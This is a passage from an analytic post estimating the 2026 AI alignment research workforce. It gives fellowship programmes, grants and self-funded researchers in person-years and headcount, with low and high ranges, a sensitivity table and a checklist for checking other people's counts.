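AI Safety Camp says its camp lasts three months, but the tracker's dates span just over 15 weeks, and the engineer example used 14. Choosing 15 weeks instead of 14 adds less than one person-year to the estimate. About 76% of the projects in the 2024 edition were on alignment, and the estimate uses the same share for 2026.

#### Fellowships at AI companies, and Astra

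More than 200 people have been Anthropic fellows since early 2025, for four months each, but Anthropic's announcement has no separate figure for 2026. Spread evenly over about 20 months, 200 fellows is 120 a year. The programme has probably grown, so the true figure for 2026 is probably higher. Fellows also work on security and model welfare, so the estimate counts 85% of their time as alignment research.

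OpenAI launched a safety fellowship in 2026 with the same dates as Astra, so about three-quarters of each fellowship falls in 2026. This estimate has no cohort size for either programme, so it uses guesses of 60 fellows across the two and 60% of their work on alignment.

#### Smaller programmes

The audit of 17 programmes gives LASR Labs 12 to 16 people per cohort, and the estimate counts one cohort of 14.

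Pivotal's third-quarter cohort had about 25 fellows for nine weeks (Pivotal, 2026), and the estimate assumes one earlier cohort of the same size. Pivotal also offers extensions of up to six months and reports an acceptance rate of about 90% for these. If that is the share of applicants accepted, it doesn't show how many fellows applied. The estimate assumes that half the fellows continued for four months, and that half of all the work was on alignment.

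ERA's summer list has 24 people, nine of whom were doing alignment research. The estimate uses the same numbers for the winter cohort. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes Kyungeun Lim, a physicist studying interpretability and how to make models forget what they have learned.

The estimate does not list the remaining programmes separately. They include fellowships at CHAI, PIBBSS and Iliad, which *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places among the most competitive technical ones, in a grid its author filled in with Claude's help. The programmes counted so far have about 1,670 places, which leaves at least 330 of Żurek's fellows unaccounted for. For the remaining programmes, the estimate adds 300 people for 12 weeks at half-time, half of them working on alignment. Because the 300 is based partly on that gap, the total can't be used to confirm Żurek's figure.

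#### Courses left out

ARENA is a taught course, so the estimate leaves it out. ARENA reports that its first 2026 course had 29 participants. The next began with 27, of whom 26 finished (ARENA, 2026). Including both courses would add 56 people to the headcount but only about five person-years. It would also count some people twice, since eight of the 26 who finished the second had come from AI safety work or another fellowship.

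### Grants and people on no list

This estimate projects earlier spending forward, which is quicker but less thorough than opening every 2026 entry in the LTFF database and every project on Manifund.

Between May 2023 and March 2024, LTFF spent enough to support about 73 people at a time. About 38% of the money paid for technical alignment research, or 28 person-years a year. Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants in the 15 months to June 2026, which comes to $1.8 million a year at their long-run average of about $15,400 per grant. If 38% of that also went to technical alignment research, it would pay for about nine person-years at $80,000 each, bringing the total to 37 person-years a year. If the average grant lasted 5.4 months and nobody renewed, about 82 people did this work over the year.

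The estimate includes no reduction for LTFF's closure in August because earlier grants were still running. It also excludes Lightcone Commons, whose first round will mostly pay for work in 2027.

The number of people living on savings or private donations is a guess, so it belongs on a separate line. The guess can start from the 446 fellows MATS had supported before 2026. In MATS's 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently. If the same share held for all 446 fellows, about 130 were independent, and some of those had grants. If 50 of them had no grant, and another 50 people without grants came from outside MATS, there would be 100 people to count. Working a third of full-time all year, they would add 33 person-years.

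Because some alumni didn't reply to the survey, the share who are independent could be anywhere from 13% to 67%, or about 60 to 300 people. The low guess uses 30 people and the high guess uses 300.

### The middle estimate

Each row applies the FTE formula to one group. The figures are rounded, so some rows are out by one.

| | People | Weeks in 2026 | Share of full week | Share on alignment | Person-years | Overlap removed | Counted |
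|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, main programmes | 330 | 10 or 12 | 1 | 0.85 | 61 | 0 | 61 |
| MATS, extensions | 225 | 10, 16 or 26 | 1 | 0.85 | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| SPAR | 900 | 13 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 35 | 4 | 32 |
| AI Safety Camp | 150 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 120 | 17 | 1 | 0.85 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| Astra and OpenAI | 60 | 16 | 1 | 0.60 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| LASR Labs | 14 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
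| Pivotal | 50 | 9, plus 17 for half | 1 | 0.50 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| ERA | 48 | 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other programmes | 300 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| Individual grants | 82 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 37 | 4 | 33 |
| Subtotal | | | | | 281 | 10 | 272 |
| Self-funded and unlisted (guess) | 100 | 52 | 0.33 | 1 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Total | | | | | 314 | 10 | 305 |

The estimate subtracts a tenth of the work in the part-time programmes and the grants to correct for overlap. The deduction is small because it covers only work counted twice for the same weeks, such as a SPAR project that someone joins during a full-time MATS extension. Nobody has measured the true overlap.

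The total of 305 is about half of McAleese's 604. Without extensions but with every subject included, the programmes alone come to about 266 person-years, compared with 460 to 580 in the first guess.

### How many people that is

The headcount is much larger. After applying the alignment shares, the programmes have about 1,250 places, including summer 2025 fellows who were still on extensions. Alumni profiles on LinkedIn show at least 23% more fellowship places than people, but that figure covers whole careers. The excess within one year should be smaller. If it is 10%, the places represent about 1,130 people, and adding 82 grantees and the 100 unlisted researchers gives roughly 1,300. Using the full 23% would give about 1,200.

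The 100-hour minimum could reduce the headcount further. A SPAR mentee who works five hours a week for 13 weeks puts in only 65 hours, and reaching 100 takes almost eight hours a week. If a third of the mentees fall short and do no other alignment research that year, the headcount drops by more than 100, while the person-years hardly change.

The 305 person-years spread over 1,300 people average about 12 full-time weeks each, but the amount varies widely between programmes. SPAR has 36% of the programme places for alignment but accounts for about a tenth of all the work in the estimate, while MATS has 27% of the places and accounts for about two-fifths.

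### Low and high values

The low and high estimates below keep each programme's alignment share fixed and change the number of people, their hours or how long they stayed.

| | Low | Middle | High | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, main programmes | 52 | 61 | 67 | Winter cohort of 60, 90 or 110; autumn cohort of 100, 120 or 126; summer cohort of 120, 120 or 126 |
| MATS, extensions | 50 | 63 | 90 | Low: 60 fellows in each of the two earlier cohorts. High: extensions average nine months |
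| SPAR | 13 | 32 | 51 | 5, 12.5 or 20 hours a week |
| AI Safety Camp | 5 | 7 | 8 | 100, 150 or 165 participants |
| Anthropic Fellows | 23 | 34 | 45 | 80, 120 or 160 fellows |
| Astra and OpenAI | 5 | 11 | 22 | 30, 60 or 120 fellows |
| LASR Labs | 3 | 4 | 8 | One cohort of 12, one of 14, or two of 16 |
| Pivotal | 4 | 8 | 14 | No extensions; half the fellows for four months; or 90% for up to six |
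| ERA | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7, 9 or 15 alignment researchers per cohort |
| Other programmes | 5 | 16 | 31 | 100, 300 or 600 people |
| Individual grants | 13 | 33 | 63 | Low: half LTFF's earlier rate and no other funder. High: almost twice the middle value |
| Subtotal | 176 | 272 | 405 | |
| Self-funded and unlisted (guess) | 10 | 33 | 100 | 30, 100 or 300 people |
| Total | 186 | 305 | 505 | |

Like McAleese's range for 2022, the totals of 186 and 505 assume that every line is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to about 260–390.

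This range is probably too narrow. Some errors are shared, since an unusually good year for funding would raise several lines at once. The alignment shares are also uncertain, and lowering all of them by a tenth would cut the programmes' total by another 24 person-years.

### What moves the result most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest at their middle values. Some of the changes reflect real uncertainty, and others are mistakes an analyst could easily make.

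| Change | Effect on the total of 305 |
|---|---|
| Count programme work on every subject, not just alignment | +99 |
| Treat SPAR mentees as full-time | +70 |
| Assume 30 or 300 self-funded and unlisted people | −23 or +67 |
| Leave out MATS extensions | −63 |
| Use 60 fellows for every MATS cohort | −52 |
| Use the low or high value for grants | −20 or +30 |
| Assume MATS extensions average nine months | +27 |
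| Assume SPAR mentees work 5 or 20 hours a week | −19 or +19 |
| Assume 100 or 600 people in other programmes | −10 or +16 |
| Assume 80 or 160 Anthropic fellows | −11 or +11 |
| Assume 100 or 165 people at AI Safety Camp | −2 or +1 |
| Ignore the two-week gap before MATS extensions | +1 |

The estimate depends most on which subjects it includes, and better data wouldn't settle that choice. Two analysts with identical records could differ by 99 person-years because only one includes governance and biosecurity, so each should report totals with and without those subjects.

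The number of unlisted people is the most important uncertainty and has the least evidence behind it. Even a rough survey figure would improve the estimate more than exact cohort sizes for all the smaller programmes. The next most useful facts would be how long 2026's individual grants lasted, how long MATS extensions last on average, and how many hours SPAR mentees actually work. Kairos could probably learn the mentees' hours with one question in its exit survey.

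The exact size of AI Safety Camp has little effect on the estimated amount of work but a larger effect on the headcount. Counting 165 participants instead of 100 adds about 50 alignment researchers, before removing people counted more than once.

### A checklist for other people's counts

- Check whether the number measures people or work. The middle estimate is either 1,300 or 305, depending on the answer.
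- Look for categories that overlap. MATS's offers by track add up to 186 for 126 people, and SPAR's projects by area add up to 166 for about 130 projects.
- Find the weekly hours of the largest part-time programme. Counting SPAR as full-time adds 70 person-years.
- Ask what happened after the main programme ended. Leaving out MATS extensions removes 63 person-years, a fifth of the total.
- Check the date of each cohort size. The audit of 17 programmes gives MATS 60 scholars, half the size of its summer 2026 cohort, and using that number throughout removes 52 person-years.
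- Separate plans, offers and attendance. SPAR planned for more than 200 mentees in autumn 2025 and had 309. ARENA selected 35 people for its second 2026 course, and 27 started.
- See which subjects the count includes. Governance, biosecurity and other topics add 99 person-years to this one.
- Ask what each percentage is a percentage of. Pivotal's 90% acceptance rate for extensions can't be used as the share of fellows who continue. For survey results, look for the response rate, which only two of the 17 audited programmes publish.
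- Find the line for people on no list. If there isn't one, the analyst has in effect assumed zero, and here the high guess was 100 person-years.
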